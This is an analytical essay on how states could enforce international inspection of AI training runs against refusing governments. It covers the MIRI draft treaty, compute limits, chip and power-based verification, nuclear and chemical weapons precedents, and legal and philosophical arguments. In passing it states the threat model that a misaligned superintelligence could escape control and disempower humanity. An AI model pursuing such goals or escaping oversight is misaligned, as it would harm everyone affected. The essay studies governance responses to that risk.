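# Enforcing international inspection of AI training against states that refuse it

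## What is to be inspected and who might refuse

International inspection of AI training is a proposed form of arms control. States would agree on a limit to how large an AI system anyone may train, and inspectors would visit training sites to check compliance. The idea borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, whose inspectors count missiles, seal containers and take samples. As of December 2026, no such agreement exists for AI. A government that wants one has to think early about states that refuse inspection, because if refusing lets a state escape the limit, the limit restrains only those that were willing to stop anyway.

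### Training runs, chips and data centres

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. The developer starts with random values and has computers adjust them repeatedly, using huge quantities of text, images or practice problems, until the model's answers become good. This computation is called the training run, and it lasts days to months. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is one FLOP. The totals are enormous, so people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros, and 10^22 is a hundredth of that.

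Ordinary processors are too slow to train large AI models, so developers use AI chips, which do many simple operations at once, and link thousands of them with fast cables so that they work as one machine. A data centre is the building that houses such machines, their power supply and their cooling. Many data centres do no training and instead host websites or run finished AI models for customers, which engineers call inference. A hall of chips doing inference looks much like one doing training, so telling the two apart would be a large part of an AI inspector's job.

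The proposals concentrate on the training run because it produces a file, which its owner can copy to another site and run on far fewer chips than training took. An inspector who arrives a month late may find idle machines and a model that nobody can take back.

### Why some people want a limit

The strictest proposals stem from worry about superintelligence, AI that exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, sets out the reasoning. Training produces weights that nobody can read well enough to know what a model will do in a new situation, so developers have no reliable way to give it a particular goal. Models are also getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A system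 that is more capable than people and has the wrong goals could permanently disempower them. Companies and states keep developing AI anyway because each expects the others to build superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues conclude that everyone has to stop together, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make such systems safe.

Scher and colleagues rely mostly on expert opinion as evidence of how likely the catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Most respondents did not put the chance that high, and a survey of researchers can't show whether the worried ones are right. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10% risk is far more than governments accept from, say, a nuclear power station.

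Other people want to slow AI for more everyday reasons. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, lists lost jobs, inequality, cyberattacks and data centres' electricity use, and quotes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of Americans called AI development too fast and 8% too slow. Someone can want a slower pace without supporting foreign inspectors, let alone the use of force on their behalf. Scher and colleagues admit several drawbacks of the MIRI proposal: the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the monitoring system.

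### The MIRI draft

The draft agreement would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, and officials would monitor them. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft also gives a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the extra training a model receives after the main run. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place would have to move them to a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, with three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many.

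The training limits are low by the industry's standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 some thirty models had each taken more than 10^25. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A state could therefore break the ban by training a model no more capable than one already in public use. Such a breach would show that the state rejects the limit, but a government considering sanctions or worse would also need to know whether the breach posed a danger.

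An H100 chip does roughly 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits training, after allowing for lost time. Sixteen of them would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. With 130 of them, which cost some $4 million at 2025 prices and fit in one room, a run would reach 10^24 in three months. A run of 10^26 FLOP over the same three months would take around 13,000. Inspectors therefore have a good chance of noticing a very large forbidden run, because of its building and power lines, but a much poorer chance of noticing one just over the limit.

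A fixed compute threshold would become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore lets officials lower the thresholds. It also restricts research into better training methods, which its supporters concede is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

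Inspectors would begin by counting chips. Most AI chips are designed by Nvidia and made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, so inspectors can compare the chips they find with sales and factory records. They can also check the count against power use. The 13,000 chips in the example above would draw roughly 18 megawatts, including cooling, and the operator of a site that used far more electricity than its declared chips could account for would have to explain the difference. The room with 130 chips would draw less than a quarter of a megawatt, which is easy to miss. Logs of which jobs ran and on how many chips help to distinguish training from inference, as does the volume of traffic between chips. For an approved run, the developer would also give inspectors its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP, and they would read the most sensitive material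 on the developer's premises.

Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough for inspectors to reach a good share of them and for whistleblowers to matter.

Almost all of this requires inspectors to be on site. Scher and colleagues wrote when methods of checking chips remotely were at an early stage, and they expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first. If a state bars inspectors, intelligence agencies could still watch from outside, but they would lack the best evidence.

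### Refusal

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a state keeps to the limits. Enforcement means making a state accept verification, or keep to the limits, by any method from diplomacy to force. Technical papers on verification commonly set enforcement aside. They work out how a state could prove that its chips did nothing forbidden, and assume that the state wants to prove it. This division of labour is reasonable, since the engineering is hard enough, but even a good technical solution doesn't deal with a state that refuses. Scher and colleagues note that the methods in their own design for catching hidden violations do nothing to stop a state from violating the limits openly.

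Scher and colleagues' design also depends more on enforcement than it might have, because it lets existing chips keep running under supervision so that people can still use today's AI. They concede that a state that decided to violate the agreement could therefore start on superintelligence quickly and leave the others little time to react. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the political will to enforce, would be enough. But they are assuming that political will, which by their own account does not yet exist even for signing the agreement.

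A state can refuse in several positions, and they differ in what it has promised and what others can do about it.

A party to the agreement may block inspectors by denying them entry or by withholding logs and access to staff. This breaches the agreement, and the other parties can cite the clause it violates. In 1993 North Korea, then a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused international inspectors access to two suspected nuclear waste sites.

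A party may also withdraw, as North Korea announced in 2003 that it would from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty requires three months' notice. The MIRI draft requires twelve, during which the departing state must cooperate while the others ensure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A large training run can easily be completed in twelve months. A state that barred inspectors as soon as it gave notice would be blocking inspection while still bound by the agreement, whereas a state that cooperated for the full notice period would leave with no further obligations and, if the clause worked, little hardware.

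A non-party is a state that never joined the agreement and so made no promises under it. India, Israel and Pakistan, for example, have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues think nearly every state would follow if the United States and China led, but they count countries outside the agreement among the main threats to it. They estimate that a halt by those two alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. The draft agreement relies first on denying non-parties chips and the equipment to make them.

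The last case is a nuclear-armed rival. Legally, it may be a party, a former party or a non-party, like any other state, but it can answer an attack with nuclear weapons, so measures conceivable against a weaker state may not be feasible. This case matters for the MIRI draft because the two states it depends on are both nuclear powers. The draft's governing council would decide by unanimity, so either state could also veto a decision against itself.

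### The range of pressure

Between accepting a refusal and going to war lie many steps. In rough order of severity, other states could:

- protest, in private or in public, and demand an explanation;
- respond with retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful, such as ending aid or expelling diplomats;
- take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits in answer to another state's prior breach, such as suspending obligations under a trade agreement;
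- seek binding sanctions from the UN Security Council;
- sabotage the project, for instance by a cyberattack on the data centre;
- strike the site from the air;
- go to war with the state.

The MIRI draft covers most of this range, from visa bans and asset restrictions to what it calls Protective Actions, which can include military action against a forbidden project.

People discussing the forcible options often confuse pre-emptive force with preventive force. Pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to happen. The usual example is Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack. Preventive force is used against a danger that the state using it expects later. In June 1981, for example, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before Iraq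 had started to operate it, because Israel feared that Iraq would eventually use it to make material for a bomb.

MIRI writes that states might "act preemptively" against others trying to build superintelligence. In most cases "preventively" would be more accurate, because the bombs would hit a training run with weeks or months left, and the harm from the finished model would be a forecast on which experts disagree.

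### Diplomacy in December 2026

No treaty provides for inspections of this kind, and the diplomatic texts of the past few months stop well short of them. In September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. It asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Neither the United States nor China signed it.

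Both were also missing from the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine states, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise to support testing by independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Another passage commits the signatories to independent third-party evaluation without that qualification, but places the work under "competent national authorities", so each government would oversee the companies in its own territory. No signatory agreed to admit another state's inspectors, and the text contains no penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, made much the same complaint, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group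 says it lacks teeth*.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He proposed no limit on training, and verifying an AI system's risks is a different task from verifying that a state keeps to a limit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so someone else will have to pursue the appeal.

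The first test of opinion came on 25 November, when a UN General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). Although the resolution deals with civilian AI and would confirm the UN's role in convening governments to discuss it, fewer than half of the states that took part supported it.

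Washington and Beijing have been talking separately, through a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and at a meeting in Shenzhen. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen on human control over major military decisions but did not explain how it would work.

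## Where a right to inspect could come from

Under international law, a state may by default keep foreign inspectors out. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that no state may exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it. Searching a data centre or questioning its engineers is an exercise of power, so a government needs such a rule before sending officials to do either. Usually the permission comes from the inspected state's consent, given either for a single visit or in advance by joining a treaty. The UN Security Council can also order a state to admit inspectors, as it ordered Iraq in 1991. Some lawyers and philosophers have looked for duties that would bind a state without its consent.

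### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear energy has the longest record of inspection by treaty. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody is diverting nuclear material to bombs. Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit those places to compare the material with the accounts. The treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises, which include the United States and China, to give this access, though each has voluntarily offered some sites for inspection.

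A state that wanted to cheat would do its bomb work somewhere it had not declared. The IAEA can request a special inspection of additional places when a state's declarations and explanations aren't enough for the Agency to do its job. Under the standard safeguards agreement, it first seeks the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the inspection essential and urgent and require the state to allow it without delay. The state is then legally obliged to let the inspectors in, but they still can't enter without its cooperation.

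North Korea tested this within a year. Its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared about 90 grams of plutonium. IAEA chemists analysed samples and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that looked like waste stores. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military and that the Agency was acting for a hostile power, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect, but the special inspection never happened. A 1994 deal with the United States postponed the inspection for years, and the deal collapsed before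 it could take place.

The right to inspect was still useful because it let the Board declare a breach about five weeks after making its demand, without proving that the two sites held anything. An AI agreement would need the same feature, because proving what a hidden data centre has computed is much harder than proving that its owner kept the inspectors out.

The IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it declares more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors look for undeclared material at more sites, usually at 24 hours' notice. Scher and colleagues count 144 such states as of June 2025. Acceptance is voluntary, and a state can later stop applying the protocol. Iran applied it from 2003 without ratifying it, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

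### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The strongest inspection right in any arms control treaty is probably in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of a suspected site anywhere on another party's territory. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) picks the team and has to give the state only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the state that asked for the inspection nor the state under suspicion takes part in that decision.

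The inspected state can still shield installations and papers unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can propose alternatives to full access. The verification annex also lets it hold inspectors at the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

The OPCW reported in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (October 2019) that no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, 22 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. There is no public record of one since. The organisation still trains for them, and in *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2021) its Director-General repeated the member states' instruction to maintain "a high standard of readiness".

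Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The requesting state has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the suspect looks innocent. The accused state may also respond with a request of its own. The U.S. government's *Condition 10(c) Report* gives a milder explanation, which is that in most cases states should try diplomacy before escalating to a challenge inspection.

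The lack of a challenge inspection in Syria is harder to excuse. Syria joined the convention in September 2013, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of Syria's declared chemical weapons. But OPCW staff had thought since 2014 that the government was hiding part of its programme, as the organisation's Director-General recalled in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. In April 2018 the United States and its allies fired missiles at Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker, of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why Washington had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

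In May 2026, after President Assad's government had fallen, an OPCW team found undeclared chemical weapons and related materials in Syria with the new government's help. A senior official described the find as a "significant amount", according to the United Nations account of her briefing to the Security Council. Nobody can say whether a challenge inspection would have found them sooner. Assad's officials might have obstructed one, though obstruction would itself have been a visible breach.

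### Article X of the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft agreement models its inspections on the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under Article X of the draft, any party may request an inspection of a suspected site when there is credible information about dangerous AI activities. The Executive Council may ask for more information before deciding. If it approves the request, the country where the site is located must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspection team, and the agreement's technical body would help by keeping lists of acceptable inspectors. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year on its territory.

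But the draft gives the decision to the council instead, whose first members are the United States and China. The council has to be unanimous here too, and no rule makes a member stand aside when it is the suspect. Suppose American intelligence finds an undeclared building in western China that draws as much power as 13,000 AI chips would. If the United States asks for an inspection and China does not agree, the request fails. China would not have breached Article X, because the duty to open the site begins only once the council has called for the inspection. The United States could do the same for a building in Texas, and either country could shield an ally. An ordinary party, such as Brazil or Japan, could not block an inspection this way.

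Scher and colleagues defend giving these two countries so much control by arguing that no agreement can work without them. The veto matters less at declared data centres, where monitoring is continuous and both American and Chinese inspectors must approve any monitored training run. It matters most at undeclared sites, which are the main reason to have challenge inspections. There, each country would have to rely on its own intelligence services, and the draft commits both to running independent verification efforts.

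Negotiators could remove the veto by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely. An inspection would go ahead unless the council stopped it, and the suspected country would have no vote, so neither country could veto an inspection of itself. Or negotiators could copy the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which at first let the United States and the Soviet Union each make 20 short-notice inspections a year of the other's sites without a committee's approval. That right covered only listed sites. An annual quota is useful mainly when states can't refuse inspections, because it protects them from harassment by too many.

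The veto looks even stranger beside the draft's provision for Protective Actions, which a single party may take on credible evidence and the council reviews only afterwards. The United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre but could bomb it without that consent. If China refused an inspection, the United States would know less about whether an attack was necessary and would have one fewer alternative to attacking.

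These are drafting faults. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the people behind the idea describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and offer the text as an illustration.

Both governments may well be unwilling to sign an agreement without the veto. But with it, the two states most able to build superintelligence could each refuse a challenge inspection without breaking the agreement.

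### States outside the agreement

Article X puts the duty to give access on "the nation in which the site is present", wording broad enough to include countries that never joined. It could not bind them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which sets out the general rules on treaties, deals with outsiders in Articles 34 to 38:

- Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a non-party without its consent.
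- Under Article 35, a non-party takes on a duty only if the parties meant to create one for it and it accepts expressly in writing.
- Under Article 36, a non-party can gain a right more easily, because the law presumes that it agrees. If it uses the right, it must meet the conditions attached.
- Under Article 37, a non-party that has accepted a duty generally can't drop it without the parties' agreement. The parties can't withdraw a right from a non-party if they meant it to be irrevocable without that state's consent.
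- Under Article 38, a rule in a treaty can come to bind non-parties if it becomes customary law, meaning general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

Under Articles 35 and 36, an AI coalition could offer a non-party access to computing services on condition that inspectors may visit. Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement for Taiwan, where TSMC is based. Taiwan already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the Agency and the United States, although it is not treated as a party to the NPT. But all these arrangements depend on the outsider's consent.

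Customary international law would do little to bind a state determined to refuse inspection. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice required widespread practice that included the states most affected by the rule. Those states would include any country with advanced AI, and a state that consistently objects while a custom is forming is generally not bound by it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and has been in force since 1970, yet India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, still have no legal duty to open all their nuclear sites.

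Article I of the MIRI draft, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives in nearly the same words, would do more than cut off supplies. It would allow only parties to own or operate AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. The parties can apply this rule to their own exports, subject to their trade commitments. But a non-party that already owns chips, or makes its own, breaks no promise by using them.

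Withdrawal raises a similar difficulty. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may give notice of withdrawal if "it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but the decision is its own. When North Korea revived its withdrawal in January 2003, it argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period in 1993 and could leave the next day. Many states disputed this, and the NPT's parties have never settled the point.

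A state that leaves a treaty remains responsible for having barred inspectors while it was bound. But a state's standard IAEA safeguards agreement lasts only as long as its membership of the NPT. In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to make exports conditional on a right to demand their equipment back if the buyer left the treaty. Chip exporters could set similar terms, or they could require inspections to continue for the life of the chips, in which case the buyer would have consented in advance to inspections after it leaves. The MIRI draft relies on removing the departing state's hardware and has no provision for routine inspections afterwards.

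### The duty to prevent harm

Even a state that has signed no treaty on AI has duties under customary international law. One is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm other states. If this duty covers dangerous AI training, a state that refuses inspection might still have obligations to other states regarding that training.

The duty's best-known source is a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, where there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and imposed limits on the smelter. Its experts had studied the smelter closely, but Canada had agreed to the arbitration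 by treaty.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) comes closer to the question of inspection. In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known of the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The Court said that every state has a general obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. But three weeks after the explosions, Britain had swept the channel for mines without Albania's permission, partly to secure evidence, and the Court held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. Albania's failure to prevent the harm gave Britain a claim against it, but no right to collect evidence in Albanian waters.

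The Court softened the result by allowing a victim to rely more freely on inference when another state controls the territory where the direct evidence would be. A court might likewise be more willing to draw conclusions from satellite images and power use if a state shuts out AI inspectors, although refusal alone would not prove a forbidden training run.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on their shared river. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant harm to its neighbour's environment, and must assess the likely effects of a risky industrial project before it begins. Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate under a river treaty, but Argentina had not proved that the mill caused unlawful pollution. Scientists from both countries later monitored the mill under an agreement the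 two governments made after the judgment.

The cases support duties to assess risks, to warn and often to consult, but they leave a state considerable freedom over how to exercise care. It could claim to meet its duty by having its own regulator supervise the training run, and other governments might have good reason to distrust that regulator without having a right to replace it. The UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers goes further. If a dispute persists, a party can have a fact-finding commission set up, and the states concerned must let it enter their territory and inspect relevant facilities. Governments wrote that access into the convention, which suggests they did not think it followed from the duty to prevent harm.

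It is also uncertain how far the duty covers AI. Fumes and polluted water physically cross a border, whereas a model might harm foreigners through a cyberattack or by escaping its developers' control. No court has yet applied the duty to a training run on those grounds. The International Court of Justice applied it to greenhouse gases in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, although their harm comes from many countries and is spread across the world. That makes an extension to AI easier to imagine, but there is far more agreement about how greenhouse gases change the climate than about the mechanisms behind forecasts of superintelligence.

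The precautionary principle is meant for risks that are serious but uncertain. Under its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Some international lawyers argue that this is a general principle of law and that it obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though the probability is disputed. The argument has some force, because conclusive proof of the risk would come too late to act on. But courts have not settled whether the principle binds states generally, and in *Pulp Mills* the International Court of Justice declined to treat it as shifting the burden of proof. A duty to take precautions would also not necessarily require states to admit foreign inspectors, since they could take other precautions.

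In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) call for urgent international legal efforts in response to technology leaders' own warnings. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If they are right, a state would find it harder to refuse an agreement on the ground that inspection can't work, but that alone wouldn't oblige it to permit an audit.

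### A moral claim to assurance

The law might be behind morality here. Suppose a man stores large drums in his cellar and the street smells of petrol. He insists that the drums hold water and won't let anyone look. His neighbours can reasonably ask for more than his word without first proving that he is about to burn the street down. He is exposing them to what may be a grave risk without their agreement, and he controls the evidence that could settle the matter.

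People outside a country that trains very powerful AI can make the same argument. If the developers' own experts think the system might kill everyone, foreigners would bear that risk without having voted for it, and nobody could compensate them afterwards. They have a claim to be shown that the risk is low or that the training isn't happening, as do the refusing state's own citizens.

The argument needs limits, because nearly everything a state does puts someone abroad at some risk. The suspicion should rest on evidence, and the possible harm should be serious. The argument also supports a right to assurance rather than a right of entry. If engineers could prove remotely that a data centre had trained nothing forbidden, or a neutral body could check this, foreigners would have no further reason to insist on sending their own officials. Anyone who demands assurance also has to provide it.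 The United States and China could hardly tell Brazil that humanity's safety requires Brazilian data centres to admit inspectors while keeping a veto over inspections of their own.

Immanuel Kant went further and argued that people may compel each other to provide this kind of security. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he considers a neighbour who is under no common law with me. Even if the neighbour has never attacked me, he denies me the assurance I need, because nothing but his own will protects me from him. Kant holds that the neighbour wrongs me by this lawless condition itself, and that I may force him either to enter a common legal order with me or to leave my neighbourhood.

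The argument fits a refusing state well. A country can't move away, and distance wouldn't protect anyone from a dangerous AI system anyway. But it could do the equivalent of leaving by giving up the large chip clusters that make it a threat. It would then choose between common inspection and doing without the hardware, much as the MIRI draft proposes.

But Kant did not think this power to compel applied between states in general. In the same essay he writes that states already have a lawful internal constitution, so others may not force them into a wider one as they might force an individual. He proposes a voluntary league to keep the peace. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he allows more coercion against an "unjust enemy", a state whose declared conduct would make peace impossible if every state followed it. His example is a state that breaks public treaties, and he says other states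 may unite against such a violation. On that reading, Kant gives more support for acting against a state that signs a treaty and then bars inspectors than against one that never joined.

His argument also requires a common order that binds both sides. I may compel my neighbour to live under law with me, but not to obey my orders. A council on which two powerful states judge their own cases looks more like rule by those states' orders than like common law between them and others.

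### The reply from sovereignty

A refusing government would answer that its people have a right to govern themselves, and that letting foreign inspectors demand entry to any large computing site would severely limit that right. Data centres hold military plans, medical records and trade secrets. Weaker countries also have reason to fear misuse, because American intelligence exploited UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s for purposes beyond disarmament. A government that accepts inspection by treaty exercises its sovereignty and can bargain over safeguards, which it could not do if others had a right to inspect without its consent.

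Self-determination is a weaker defence against inspection when the danger reaches other people. A country's citizens may decide how they are taxed or what their schools teach, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk of death everyone else must accept. An unelected government that refuses inspectors also can't easily claim to be expressing its people's choice.

The harder objection is that someone has to decide whether the danger is serious enough. Experts disagree widely about superintelligence, and if one state's fear were enough to create a right of entry, powerful states would have a convenient pretext for entering others. This problem would not arise in the same form if a body independent of the main AI powers judged the evidence and could send inspectors to all of them. But those powers would have to consent to creating such a body, and the United States and China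 would be giving up the control that the MIRI draft leaves them.

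## How a demand for inspection differs from a demand for trade

Powerful states have forced their way into closed countries before, usually to trade, and often claimed that the closed country was in the wrong. A government that refuses AI inspectors can cite that history and argue that the demand for inspection is the same demand with a better excuse. The comparison deserves an answer, which depends mostly on how a refusal affects people outside the country.

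### Vitoria on travel and trade

In 1539 Francisco de Vitoria, a theologian at Salamanca, lectured on what could justify Spanish rule in the Americas. In *The First Relectio*, the text of that lecture, he rejected most of the usual justifications, arguing that the Pope had no jurisdiction over the native peoples and that neither their sins nor their refusal to become Christians gave Spain a cause for war. He then listed the grounds he thought valid, beginning with travel and trade.

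He argued that Spaniards may travel to the native peoples' lands and live there as long as they do no harm. He gave fourteen reasons, of uneven quality. One is that people could originally go anywhere, and never meant to give up that freedom when they divided the world into property. Another is that banishment is a punishment, so a ruler who expels harmless strangers punishes the innocent. He applied the same rule to trade. Spaniards may bring in goods that the country lacks and take away gold and silver. Native rulers may not stop their subjects from trading with them, and Spain's princes may not forbid the trade either.

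A ruler who denies these rights therefore wrongs the Spaniards. Vitoria writes in *De Indis* that the only just cause of war is a wrong received, and that slight wrongs are not enough. The Spaniards must first explain themselves and show that they come in peace. If they meet force, they may defend themselves and build forts. If nothing else makes them safe, they may seize cities. If people persist in trying to destroy them, they may take captives and depose rulers.

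Vitoria made an exception for people who attack out of reasonable fear, as they may when armed and much stronger strangers arrive. He considered such attackers innocent, so the Spaniards may only defend themselves, with as little damage as they can.

By 1539 Spain had conquered Mexico and much of Peru. Lester (2018), in *Early International Law and the Foreigner*, argues that Vitoria was justifying colonisation after the fact, and that the foreigner whose rights he described was always a European. The native peoples had no ships to take them to Spain, so they could not use the same rights there. Vitoria also did not extend his argument to the Jews and Muslims whom Spain was persecuting and expelling at home.

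### Pufendorf, Vattel and Kant

The German jurist Samuel Pufendorf thought Vitoria had mistaken a courtesy for a legal right. In *Of the Law of Nature and Nations* (1672), he placed admitting strangers and opening markets among the "Mutual Duties of Humanity", which a decent nation performs but which others can't normally exact by force. He thought a host could also ask how many strangers were coming, for how long and why, before deciding whether to let them in.

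The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel sharpened the distinction in 1758 by separating perfect rights, which the holder may enforce, from imperfect rights, which only entitle the holder to ask. In *Of a Nation Considered in Its Relation to Others*, Vattel accepts that nations ought to trade, but makes each the sole judge of whether a particular trade suits it. A nation that refuses does not have to give reasons, because it has only declined to make another nation better off and has not made it worse off. Vattel rejected the complaint that native Americans would not trade, calling it a "colourable veil" over Spanish greed.

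Vattel treated security differently from trade. He held that every nation has a perfect right to security, so it may use force against anyone who is actually trying to injure it. It may even act first, though not on "vague and uncertain suspicions".

In his 1795 essay on perpetual peace, Kant gave strangers a limited right of hospitality. A peaceful visitor may present himself and propose dealings, and the host may not treat him as an enemy. But the host may turn him away unless that would cost the visitor his life. Kant thought Europe's trading states had confused visiting with conquering, and he praised China and Japan for restricting their access.

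### The opening of China and Japan

From 1757 China's government confined Western sea trade to the port of Canton. British merchants there sold Indian opium, which Chinese law forbade. In March 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, shut the foreign merchants in their quarter until they gave up more than 20,000 chests of the drug, which he destroyed. Britain sent a fleet the next year. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, wanted redress for the treatment of British subjects, payment for the opium and security for future trade. The House of Commons rejected a motion against the government's conduct by nine votes. Under the Treaty of Nanking of August 1842, China opened five ports, gave up Hong Kong and agreed to pay 21 million dollars.

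John Quincy Adams, the former American president, gave a more general defence in an 1841 lecture. He argued that nations have a duty to trade, and that China's refusal to do so on equal terms was the real cause of the war. But China was already trading, and the goods Lin destroyed were contraband. Even Vitoria allowed only trade that did the host country no harm, which could hardly have included opium. China had the better complaint, because foreigners were bringing in a dangerous drug and Lin had drafted a letter asking Queen Victoria to stop the supply.

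Japan had limited its Western trade to the Dutch at Nagasaki since about 1640. In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy brought four warships into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo. He carried a letter from President Fillmore asking for trade, coal and good treatment for shipwrecked American sailors. He warned that he would return with a larger force, and did so in February 1854. Under the treaty signed that March, Japan opened two ports for supplies and promised to help castaways. A second treaty, in 1858, granted a general right to trade.

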